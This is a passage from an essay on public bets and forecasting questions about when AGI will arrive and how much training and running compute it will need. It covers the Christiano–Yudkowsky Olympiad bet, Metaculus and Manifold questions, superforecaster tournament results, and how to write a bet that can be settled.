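Readers also objected that the bet didn't test the claim it was a response to. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance shouldn't bet on it at even odds, which break even at 50%, and the 2030 bet broke even only at 75%. Barnett replied that his seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than AGI. One reader answered that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes.

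Losing the bet led Barnett to move his forecasts earlier. Over about two years, his median date for AI that does very well on college exams went from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life went from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines* he explained that the 2047 date allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. Without those, he leaned towards transformative AI before 2039. He had always thought there was a large gap between doing well on tests and changing the economy, and losing gave him little reason to abandon that idea because the bet didn't cover it.

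### The Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of late 2021 arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. They struggled to name an event on which they disagreed. The best example they found was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They staked their reputations, but no money, on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%.

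In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, although both men had thought the event unlikely. Christiano was right in a separate prediction about the hardest problem, which neither system solved. He had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve it.

The result is only modest evidence about whose judgement to trust. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano may also have misjudged the contest. Barnett mentions Daniel Paleka's suggestion that Christiano, who competed in 2008, had exaggerated how hard it is to win gold.

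The outcome is even weaker evidence about how much compute AGI will need, because Christiano's V100 and Yudkowsky's 286 are both at the low end of the estimates. The two men disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance toward AGI. They based their bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, which gives an AI the same 4.5 hours a day as a student but doesn't limit its computing power.

### Doom and jobs

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, "or what they supposedly imply". He has suggested betting on global catastrophes, unemployment, economic growth or energy use. One person who considered the offer thought $10,000 might be too little to be worth the trouble.

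Grilo has already made one such bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes his €10,000 bet that humanity will survive AI until the end of 2027. The economist Bryan Caplan has a similar bet with Yudkowsky that runs until the start of 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if humanity died out. If humanity survives, both sceptics win their bets, but that would be poor evidence that AGI needs a lot of hardware, because AGI might have arrived and been harmless.

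Bets about jobs may also fail to test when AGI will arrive, because employers may take years to adopt AGI. Unemployment in the United States was 4% in 2024, and Grilo gave less than a one-in-three chance that it would exceed 8% in 2027. Someone who expects AGI by then could agree with him.

In 2026 Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader challenged him to bet at 3:1 that employment in those jobs would be collapsing by the end of 2027. But Alexander had also given only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to do them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. He could therefore lose a bet on employment even if he was right about AGI.

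*A bet for Samo Burja* proposes a bet on AGI itself. Burja had said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI in the next 20 to 50 years but not in the next five. The post's author, a former machine-learning engineer, offered him $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive within five, with a Metaculus question to decide the result. At those odds the author would need to be more than 91% confident to expect a profit. Betting on AGI itself avoids the problem of slow adoption, but it doesn't test anyone's compute estimate.

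### What a win says about compute

If a computer passed Kurzweil and Kapor's test in 2029, the result would be compatible with almost every estimate of running compute discussed so far. A company with a million H100s could run the program whether matching a brain takes 1e14, 1e17 or 1e20 FLOP/s, because even the highest figure requires only 100,000 of those chips. We would learn more if the company revealed what hardware it had used. Passing on 20 H100s would show that two hours of convincing conversation needs no more than about 2e16 FLOP/s, though a judge's questions wouldn't cover everything an AGI has to do.

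A failure would be just as hard to interpret. The software might be missing, the computer might be too small, or nobody may have trained a model to pass as human for two hours. Similarly, a gold medal in 2025 shows that the training compute used that year was enough for Olympiad mathematics, but not how much less would have been enough or how much more an AGI will take.

None of these bets is about how many FLOP AGI will require. The closest is the second condition in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, which concerns the size of a training run, regardless of what the resulting model can do.

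A small prize dealt more directly with the estimates. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered $250 to anyone who would carefully check Jacob Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. Aguirre and Byrnes disagreed about the same issue, and people can examine it without waiting for AGI. Much of the discussion that followed was about how much energy it takes to move a bit along a wire. Even a clear answer would not settle the FLOP figure, because a brain that uses most of its energy to move information could be very efficient while doing fairly little arithmetic.

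## Forecasting questions open to the public

Unlike the bets, some public forecasting questions are directly about how much compute AGI will need, though the answers may not be known for decades. Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the entries into a community prediction. Its users have also forecast how large the biggest training runs will be by particular dates, some of which have passed.

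### How much AGI will take

Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked Metaculus users how much computing power it would take to run a machine that thinks as well as a person at roughly human speed. For the question, he assumed that by 2075 someone will have emulated a whole brain, built an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or matched human intelligence some other way. The question can resolve once someone publishes an estimate accurate to within a factor of five. Aguirre meant it more to collect estimates than to make a prediction.

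The public's estimates are as scattered as the experts'. The 126 people who have answered on Metaculus give a median of 1.6e17 FLOP/s, about half the figure Byrnes quoted in 2023. The middle half of their combined distribution runs from 3.5e14 to 5.4e19 FLOP/s, a factor of about 150,000. That range is equivalent to anywhere from a third of an H100 GPU to 54,000 of them.

The tails are also wide, with the community giving a 7% chance that less than 1e12 FLOP/s will be enough and a 4% chance that AGI will take more than 1e26. Interpolating between the published points gives roughly a one-in-five chance that the arithmetic of a single RTX 4090 is enough. Byrnes gives 75% for a gaming PC, even though the AGI he has in mind is more demanding. The highest figures are far above the ceiling that the brain's energy supply suggests, so anyone who expects more than 1e26 is presumably thinking of very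 wasteful software. The forecasters probably had the same brain estimates as everybody else, so their median is better read as a summary of the disagreement than as new evidence.

The nearest equivalent for training compute is Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*. It concerns the largest run before the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. By July 2025, seven users had answered it, and the forecast has fluctuated since.

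| Date | Median FLOP | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.5e29 | 6.9e27 to 1.6e31 | 7 |
| October 2025 | 3.7e29 | 1.4e28 to 9.3e31 | 7 |
| June 2026 | 5.5e30 | 4.1e28 to 1.1e39 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 1.9e30 | Not given | 9 |

The median rose 37-fold in eleven months, while only one person joined, and then fell to about a third of its peak when a ninth forecaster joined. With so few forecasters, one new or revised forecast can move the median by more than the computing power used in real training runs grows in a year.

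The figures are at least compatible with the hardware projections. The July 2025 median is close to the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thinks will be feasible by 2030. If compute then grew by 50% a year, developers would reach 1.9e30 FLOP around 2035 and 5.5e30 around 2038. In June 2026, the median forecast for the date of transformative AI among 174 people on Metaculus was June 2039.

But the largest run before an economic boom may be much larger than the run that produces the first AGI. Metaculus users expect about five years between AGI and world economic growth above 25%. If training compute grew by 50% a year, the record run would be about eight times larger by the end of that period. At the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, it would be about 3,000 times larger. The forecasts are also for physical compute, used with whatever methods developers have by then, so they aren't directly comparable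 with Cotra's anchors.

One question is about whether AGI could need very little compute. In *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, Haiku (2025) asked whether someone will train an AGI for no more than $100,000, in 2025 dollars, on hardware that individuals can buy. The limit includes the market value of the hardware and the electricity, but not salaries or earlier experiments, and the developer can't use rented cloud computers. Buying the forty RTX 4090s in the earlier example at their launch price would leave $36,000 for electricity and the rest of the hardware. Haiku wants to find out whether governments could still control AGI by controlling the supply of chips.

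In November 2025 the community prediction was 5%, from 13 forecasters. A Manifold market of the same name, where people trade with play money, had stood at 54% that July. It had about as few participants, so neither number deserves much weight. For forty cards to train an AGI by the end of 2039, better methods would have to cut the computing requirement a little more than twofold a year if AGI would take 5e26 FLOP today, or more than threefold a year if it would take 1e29. Most of the measured rates are fast enough for the lower requirement and several are fast enough for the higher one, which makes 5% look low to anyone who expects AGI from runs of that size.

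The rules also let a developer start from somebody else's free model, as long as that model clearly isn't an AGI, and count only the cost of the additional training. The starting model could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an AGI built this way wouldn't show that AGI needs little compute in total. It would still be bad news for anyone hoping to control AGI through chips.

Forecasts from larger crowds can also be out of date, because people often enter a forecast and never update it. In June 2026, the 28 forecasters on another Metaculus question expected the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries to differ by only 3.6e25 FLOP in training compute in 2030. Grok 4 alone used 5e26 FLOP, so a gap that small would require the two sides to finish within a few per cent of each other. Many of these forecasts probably date from when training runs were smaller.

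Forecasts on related questions can also conflict with each other. Another 53 people expected the largest model of 2030 to have about 1.3e15 parameters. Training a dense model of that size on even one token per parameter would take 1e31 FLOP, fifty times as much as the largest run Epoch AI considers feasible by then. A model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token could be trained with far less compute, but it is doubtful that all 53 people had such a model in mind.

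### Training runs that have been and gone

The question *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) opened on Metaculus in January 2019. The 68 people who answered gave a 70% chance that someone would complete a training run of that size, 6e23 operations, before the end of the year, but nobody did.

Their confidence probably came from an analysis by OpenAI. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, but researchers with more data later put the doubling time at about six months. A developer who started 2019 with a run the size of AlphaStar's, at 1.3e23 FLOP, would have needed 2.2 doublings to reach the threshold. At OpenAI's rate that would have taken seven and a half months, which made a yes likely. At the slower rate it would have taken 13 months, and the answer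 would narrowly have been no.

In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, 43 people forecast what the record would be on 14 January 2022. Their median forecast was 17,000 petaFLOP/s-days. The result was about 20% lower, at 13,500, or about 1.2e24 FLOP, which is roughly twice Avogadro's number.

That question was part of a prize tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared 69 of the tournament's forecasts with the results. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests of AI and overestimated growth in compute. The table gives some of the compute results, using the community's figures for the first row and Metaculus's own weighted forecast for the others.

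| Quantity | Median forecast | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by January 2022, petaFLOP/s-days | 17,000 | 7,700–37,300 | 13,500 |
| Largest training run by February 2023, petaFLOP/s-days | 57,300 | 26,900–116,700 | 31,700 |
| Fastest supercomputer, November 2022, 1e18 FLOP/s | 1.28 | 1.02–1.49 | 1.10 |
| The 500 fastest supercomputers together, November 2022, 1e18 FLOP/s | 5.4 | 4.7–6.2 | 4.9 |
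| Best graphics card, January 2022, benchmark points per dollar | 69 | 64–74 | 23 |

All five results are below the median, but only the last is a bad miss. Graphics cards became much more expensive after the pandemic because of broken supply chains and demand from cryptocurrency miners, which is weak evidence about AI. The supercomputer results aren't much more relevant because, as Prieto points out, those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs.

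The two rows about training runs matter more, and the second depends heavily on the date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after the deadline, and presumably had finished training it by then. Training took about 2e25 FLOP, or roughly 230,000 petaFLOP/s-days, which is four times the median forecast and twice the top of the middle half. If the deadline had been a month later, the same forecasts would have looked far too low. Prieto gives a similar warning about his results as a whole, because most of the questions came due before GPT-4's release or very soon after it.

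Metaculus users also underestimated the cost of training. On the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, their median for the first date to resolve was $128 million, with a middle 50% range of $60 million to $214 million. The result was $178 million. Their medians for later dates were $379 million and $873 million.

### The superforecasters and Cotra's inputs

The most systematic test of the assumptions behind a compute-based forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They worked in teams and had to explain their reasoning to each other.

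Three of their questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the answers into her terms. The last column of the table adds later evidence.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 for 2025 (revised in 2022 from 4e17) | 7e17 for 2024 | Above the superforecasters' 90% range by 2023, on Epoch AI's estimate |
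| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Too early to judge, since the forecasts run to 2100 and 2050 |
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About nine months, if spending grew 2.5-fold a year |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About eight months for language models |

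The superforecasters' worst error was about spending. Their median forecast, a cost of $35 million doubling every 8.4 years, reaches only about $300 million in 2050, and GPT-4.5 passed that some 25 years early. The top of their 90% range for 2050 is about $1 billion, which Grok 4 may already have cost.

Their reasons were sensible at the time. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the comparison with the institute, quotes teams that thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for years. Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Developers also seemed to be running out of text, and one team expected this to lead to smaller models and less compute in the near term. Another team noted that on the trend OpenAI had identified, the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The Metaculus users of 2019 had probably trusted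 that trend too much. By 2022 it had clearly failed, and the superforecasters overcorrected by assuming that spending would hardly grow.

The price comparison is less clear than the table suggests. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra assumed that big companies pay two to three times less than the ordinary rental price. She also expected gains from less precise arithmetic and from chips that move data less. By 2023 Epoch AI's estimate supported her forecast, but other calculations don't. Someone who rents an H100 at $3 an hour and uses it at 40% of its top speed gets about 5e17 FLOP per dollar, which is nearer to the superforecasters' figure than to her revised one. A company that owns its chips may get several times more FLOP per dollar.

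The superforecasters predicted how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed more accurately than Cotra did, although everyone underestimated the pace. Their question was easier than hers, since the tournament asked only how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet at classifying images. If the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found had kept growing at the same pace, it would have reached 382-fold by 2024 and almost 10,000-fold by 2030, but most forecasters expected the pace to slow.

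Cotra's model gives a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' figures in place of her own, the chance falls to 20% and the median date moves to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending causes more of that delay than any other input, and it is also the forecast that events have most clearly contradicted. Hadshar reports that the median date in Epoch AI's Direct Approach also moves later, from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and to 2052 with the experts'.

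The superforecasters were far more sceptical than either model. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35%. They must therefore have doubted her compute requirements, or doubted that enough compute would lead to such growth, but we can't tell which from their forecasts of prices and spending. Their answers also weren't fully consistent, since they gave only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100.

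By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests, including the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, so the superforecasters did worse than both Christiano and Yudkowsky.

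Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend, and there was no sign that their combined forecast beat it either. This was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, where extending a trend is hard to improve on. But spending on training runs was changing fast, and there too a forecaster would have done better by extending recent growth than by arguing that it had to stop. This method works only if the trend is right, as the Avogadro question shows.

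### Questions still open

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has the most straightforward test of whether training runs are still growing. In September 2025 it opened a question on whether a model published by the end of May 2027 will have used at least 1e27 FLOP, with separate forecasts for American developers and all others. The question will be resolved using the developer's own statement about compute or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI labels it speculative.

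The threshold is twice Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would have crossed it within about five months of Grok 4's release. The largest site implied by Epoch AI's trend for June 2026 could complete a run that size in 36 days, so if the question resolves no, a lack of hardware is unlikely to be the reason. It could be that nobody outside the company was able to estimate the size of the run.

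Forecasts of the total stock of chips are less affected by this secrecy. In October 2025 Metaculus users expected the world to have 65 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, although only three people had answered. That is a little over four times the January 2026 stock, so the stock would roughly double each year, which is slower than its recent growth. Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) drew 85 forecasters, who expected the organisation with the most compute to hold 25% of the total in January 2028.

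Multiplying the two gives that organisation about 16 million H100-equivalents, more than existed worldwide two years earlier. A 90-day training run on all of them at 40% utilisation would use 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. The same run on a fifth of them would use 1e28 FLOP, which matches Cotra's lowest estimate, the adjusted lifetime anchor, before counting any improvement in methods since 2020. If these forecasts are right, one company could test that estimate in 2028 with a fifth of its chips.

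The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which covered the building of very large data centres and the use of AI in AI research. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

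## Writing a question that can be settled

Running an AGI on a single gaming PC would prove that AGI needs no more computing power than that. If nobody has done it, the PC may be too small, or the right software may not exist yet, and waiting longer can't rule out the second explanation. The same is true of training runs. A demonstration can therefore show that a requirement is low, but nothing can show for certain that it is high. This is why a bet between people with low and high estimates needs a deadline. If the deadline passes without a demonstration, the person with the high estimate wins, even though nobody has shown that the estimate was right.

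### What the absence of AGI shows

The absence of AGI is still evidence. Suppose someone thinks the training requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the twelve orders of magnitude between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP and isn't an AGI. If every large enough training run produced an AGI, that would rule out all requirements below 5e26:

**share ruled out = (log₁₀ 5e26 − 24) ÷ 12 = 2.7 ÷ 12 ≈ 22%**

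The rest of the probability then covers 9.3 orders of magnitude, and the median rises from 1e30 to about 2e31 FLOP.

But a large enough run might fail because the developer trained the model badly. Grok 4 itself may be an example. Transformer reports that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' improvements in methods. If a large enough run had only a 50% chance of producing an AGI, the probability that the requirement is below 5e26 would fall from 22% to 13%, instead of to zero.

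Epoch AI allows for this in its forecast from the Direct Approach. It treats transformative AI as something that arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs:

**expected arrivals per year = (training compute ÷ requirement)^0.3**

If developers train at a scale of 1e25 FLOP for a year, the chance that the year passes without producing transformative AI is 14% if the requirement is 1e24 FLOP, 37% if it is 1e25, 61% if it is 1e26 and 97% if it is 1e30. A year without transformative AI is therefore strong evidence against the lowest requirements and very weak evidence against the high ones. These figures are only an illustration, because they depend on the choice of 0.3 for the exponent, which controls how gradual the update is.

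The evidence also applies only to the methods developers have used so far. If AGI would take 1e29 FLOP with today's methods, and methods become three times as efficient each year, the requirement would fall to 4e26 FLOP in five years, less than Grok 4 used. So even if 5e26 FLOP is too little for AGI today, it may be enough in 2031.

The absence of AGI is even weaker evidence of how much computing power is needed to run one. Millions of gaming cards exist and none runs an AGI, but no data centre is known to run one either, so the most likely explanation is that nobody has the software.

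### The bar for AGI

Any bet about AGI also has to define it. Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive, with quite different bars. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* has the lower bar, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of the Metaculus question with the higher bar. The medians are from Metaculus in late October 2026, when the two questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

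| | Weaker bar | Stronger bar |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average |
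| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model Ferrari from instructions, and solving 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming test APPS at the first attempt |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both bars require a single system that can, for example, explain its answers to exam questions. This stops a developer from passing with a collection of separate programs. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer is enough to settle either question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote.

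The weaker question's original title used the term "Artificial General Intelligence", and Metaculus now calls the same target "weakly general AI". The median forecast date keeps getting later. When a trader on Manifold opened a related market, it was 18 October 2025. By the end of August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and it has since moved another four and a half months later.

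AI improved a great deal over that time, so the tests are probably part of the reason for the delay. One condition is that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web almost certainly fails that condition, however good it is at mathematics. Another test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game that companies have little reason to spend time on. One trader bet against Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which at one point stood at 29%, because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. Another refused to bet because the market depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

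In October 2026, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts. But the official date is when someone first describes the system publicly, even if the ruling comes much later, so others may have chosen past dates because they believe a qualifying system already exists.

The stronger bar is too high for a bet about compute, because it requires assembling a model car, which tests hands, cameras and motors as well as thinking. An AI could be good enough at intellectual work years before anyone builds a robot that passes. Yet the bar may be too low in other respects. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, though only a handful of people had traded. The market's creator will decide whether it would be absurd to use the term AGI for the system that passes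 the Metaculus test, and suggests asking whether any basic limitation stops it from running a company or developing medicines. This is closer to what people mean by AGI, but it leaves the outcome to one person's judgement.

### What counts as training compute

A bet on training compute also needs a figure for the compute used, and the developer may never publish one. Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* has this problem. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards a model needs. In November 2025 the market's creator decided that Claude Opus 4.5 qualified as the first ASL-3 model, but wouldn't settle the market until someone published a credible figure for its training compute.

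Failed training runs are even harder to find out about. Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt* was about a possible earlier attempt to train GPT-5, and at one point it stood at 7%. That probability combines the chance that OpenAI abandoned a run with the chance that a reputable news source would report it, and readers can't separate the two.

Outside estimates can fill some of the gaps. If a developer reveals neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1e24. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because longer reasoning before an answer also raises their scores.

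Estimates of a model's training compute can fall on either side of a threshold, depending on the evidence used. Epoch AI used GPT-4.5's test scores to estimate its training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation is between 1.2e26 and 5.7e26 FLOP. The outcome of a bet on whether GPT-4.5 used more than 1e26 FLOP would therefore have depended on which estimate the bettors used.

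*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends estimating compute from both the hardware and the model's design, then taking the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. If the two estimates are 6e26 and 1.5e27 FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.05e27 but the harmonic mean is 8.6e26, so a bet on whether compute exceeded 1e27 FLOP would depend on which average was used.

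Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computing to count. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is private, but not if anyone can access it, so a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing its data. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a company that makes its own data shouldn't appear to use more compute than one that buys the same data. But they count the compute used for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, since those attempts depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training another model.

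Epoch AI includes the compute used to train the base model in its total, even if another company trained it, but records fine-tuning compute separately. Suppose a company uses 4e26 FLOP for pretraining, 2e26 for reinforcement learning, 5e26 for private synthetic data and 3e26 for a run it abandons.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as in Epoch AI's main figure if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning | 4e26 |
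| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Erben and colleagues recommend | 6e26 |
| Those two and private synthetic data, as the Commission requires | 1.1e27 |
| Everything, including the abandoned run | 1.4e27 |

Which of these totals to use depends on the bet's purpose. The abandoned run should count in a bet on how much compute it takes to discover AGI, but not in one on how much someone needs to repeat a known method. It is harder to decide whether to count the training of a larger model that generated synthetic data, because that model may supply data for dozens of others. Epoch AI treats this as an open question. Bettors should agree on an answer in writing before either of them knows which one would help their side.

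### Who decides

Most questions about training compute rely on Epoch AI's estimates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a run of 1e27 FLOP at least has a backup. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates and the developer says nothing, the initiative will consult experts and other research organisations. It will also cancel the question if a model published before September 2025 turns out to have crossed the threshold. Cancelling is reasonable for a question about the future, but it would give no credit to forecasters who correctly thought runs were larger than people believed.

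A question that accepts even Epoch AI's speculative estimates is easier to settle, but the answer could easily be wrong. The 90% interval for these estimates extends 31-fold in each direction, so for an estimate of 1e27 FLOP it runs from about 3e25 to 3e28.

The outcome of Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* could depend heavily on such an estimate. The question divided the possible answers into six ranges, most about threefold wide. It would resolve to the range containing OpenAI's own figure or, if OpenAI gave none, the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, traders gave a 60% chance that training it would take more than 4.5e26 FLOP. One commenter extended the trend from Grok 3 and expected about 1e27.

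Epoch AI judges that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, GPT-5 falls in one of the two lowest ranges, which traders had given a combined 11% chance. If GPT-4.5 took the most compute that the hardware estimate allows, GPT-5 could be in any of the lowest four. If Epoch AI published a figure of 2e26 FLOP for GPT-5 with its lowest confidence grade, the 90% interval would overlap all six ranges.

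The rules sensibly covered what would happen if OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 by the end of 2027, how to treat a number exactly on a boundary, and whether low-precision arithmetic counted. But the first version had overlapping ranges, and a trader had to ask how an answer in two of them would be handled. Tamay Besiroglu, who ran the market, changed the ranges after people had already bought positions, and one trader sold because the new options no longer matched what they had bought. Besiroglu had also co-written the Direct Approach at Epoch AI, whose database would probably determine the result. Nothing suggests this caused a problem, but bettors with real money at stake might prefer a more independent arrangement.

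The database can change during a bet. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in June 2024 it redefined its confidence grades as 90% intervals, and in July 2025 it extended its documentation from notable models to all the machine-learning models it records. Epoch AI will also have more models to estimate, since it projected that the number of notable models above 1e26 FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. A bet should specify whether the first or the latest estimate counts, on what date, and how long the bettors will wait for a figure.

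Asking what someone will later forecast, rather than what will happen years from now, doesn't necessarily make a question easier to settle. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* had 23 people predict what one person, Buck, would conclude about the largest training run before 2030. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

### The fine print on a $100,000 AGI

Haiku's question about training an AGI on cheap hardware before 2040 deals with several of these problems. Anyone who fine-tunes a free model must be separate from whoever made it. Otherwise, a large company could do nearly all the work on an enormous cluster and have its own staff finish it on a few gaming cards. The base model must also "uncontroversially" fall short of AGI, which may still lead to disputes because people already disagree about which models are AGI.

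The ban on cloud computers makes sense for a question about government control, because governments could monitor a cloud company more easily than cards in somebody's house. A bet on the amount of computation wouldn't need the ban, since a FLOP counts the same wherever it is run.

The spending limit also makes it a poor question about FLOP. The limit applies to the hardware's market value at the time of use, so if chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, $100,000 will buy about 40 times as much computing power at the end of 2039 as in 2025. The question could resolve yes even if AGI needs far more compute than today's gaming PCs can supply.

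Haiku will annul the question if AI wipes out or disempowers humanity before anyone meets the criteria, or if an advanced AI stops individuals from building AGI on any hardware. If a cheap AGI causes the catastrophe, the answer is still yes. A forecast of 5% therefore means a 5% chance of a yes, given that the question isn't annulled. Someone who expects a large company's AI to take over should leave those futures out of the forecast.

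### A bet about one gaming PC

Running compute is easier to bet on than training compute, because judges can inspect the machine. Suppose Anna thinks a gaming PC is enough for AGI, and Ben expects it to take 1e17 FLOP/s, or about a hundred H100s. They could agree on these terms:

1. The judges commission 20 unpublished pieces of intellectual work in ten fields. Each takes a professional about 40 hours, and five of them require learning software or rules that the judges have invented.
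2. A system passes if graders who don't know who did the work rate it at least as good as the median of three professionals on 16 of the 20. It gets the same number of hours as they do.
3. Anna's machine is a PC with one RTX 4090 and 128 gigabytes of main memory. Ben's is a server with eight H100s. Newer machines qualify if the judges limit them to the same arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. The machine has no network connection, but the system and the professionals get the same offline library.
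4. Anyone may train the system, with any amount of compute.
5. The clock starts when a system first passes on hardware of any size. Anna wins if one passes on the PC within three years. Ben wins if none has passed even on the server by then. If one passes on the server but not on the PC, both keep their money.
6. The bet is void if no system has passed on any hardware by the end of 2037, or if a catastrophe, a law or an AI prevents people from trying.
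7. Anna and Ben each name a judge, and those two choose a third. All three name substitutes. They have 90 days to decide a claim, and if they can't, both bettors keep their money.

The fifth term removes the date of AGI from the bet, so Anna doesn't lose merely because AGI arrives late or nobody has invented it. The three years come from Byrnes's forecast, though he starts counting when the method becomes widely known. If a company keeps its method secret, Anna has a worse chance than under his version.

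The machines need fixed specifications because "a gaming PC" will mean something different later. At 30% improvement a year, a PC in 2040 could have about 40 times the arithmetic speed of one in 2026, close to that of Ben's server. The server does about 8e15 FLOP/s, a twelfth of what Ben expects AGI to need, so he would still win if the true figure were a tenth of his estimate. If it were 1e15 FLOP/s, it would fall in the middle range, where nobody wins.

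Hiring three professionals for the exam at $100 an hour would cost $240,000, plus grading, so whoever claims that a system passes should pay for it. A company that had an AGI on a gaming PC could easily afford this, but Anna might have to raise the money herself if the developer didn't care about her bet.

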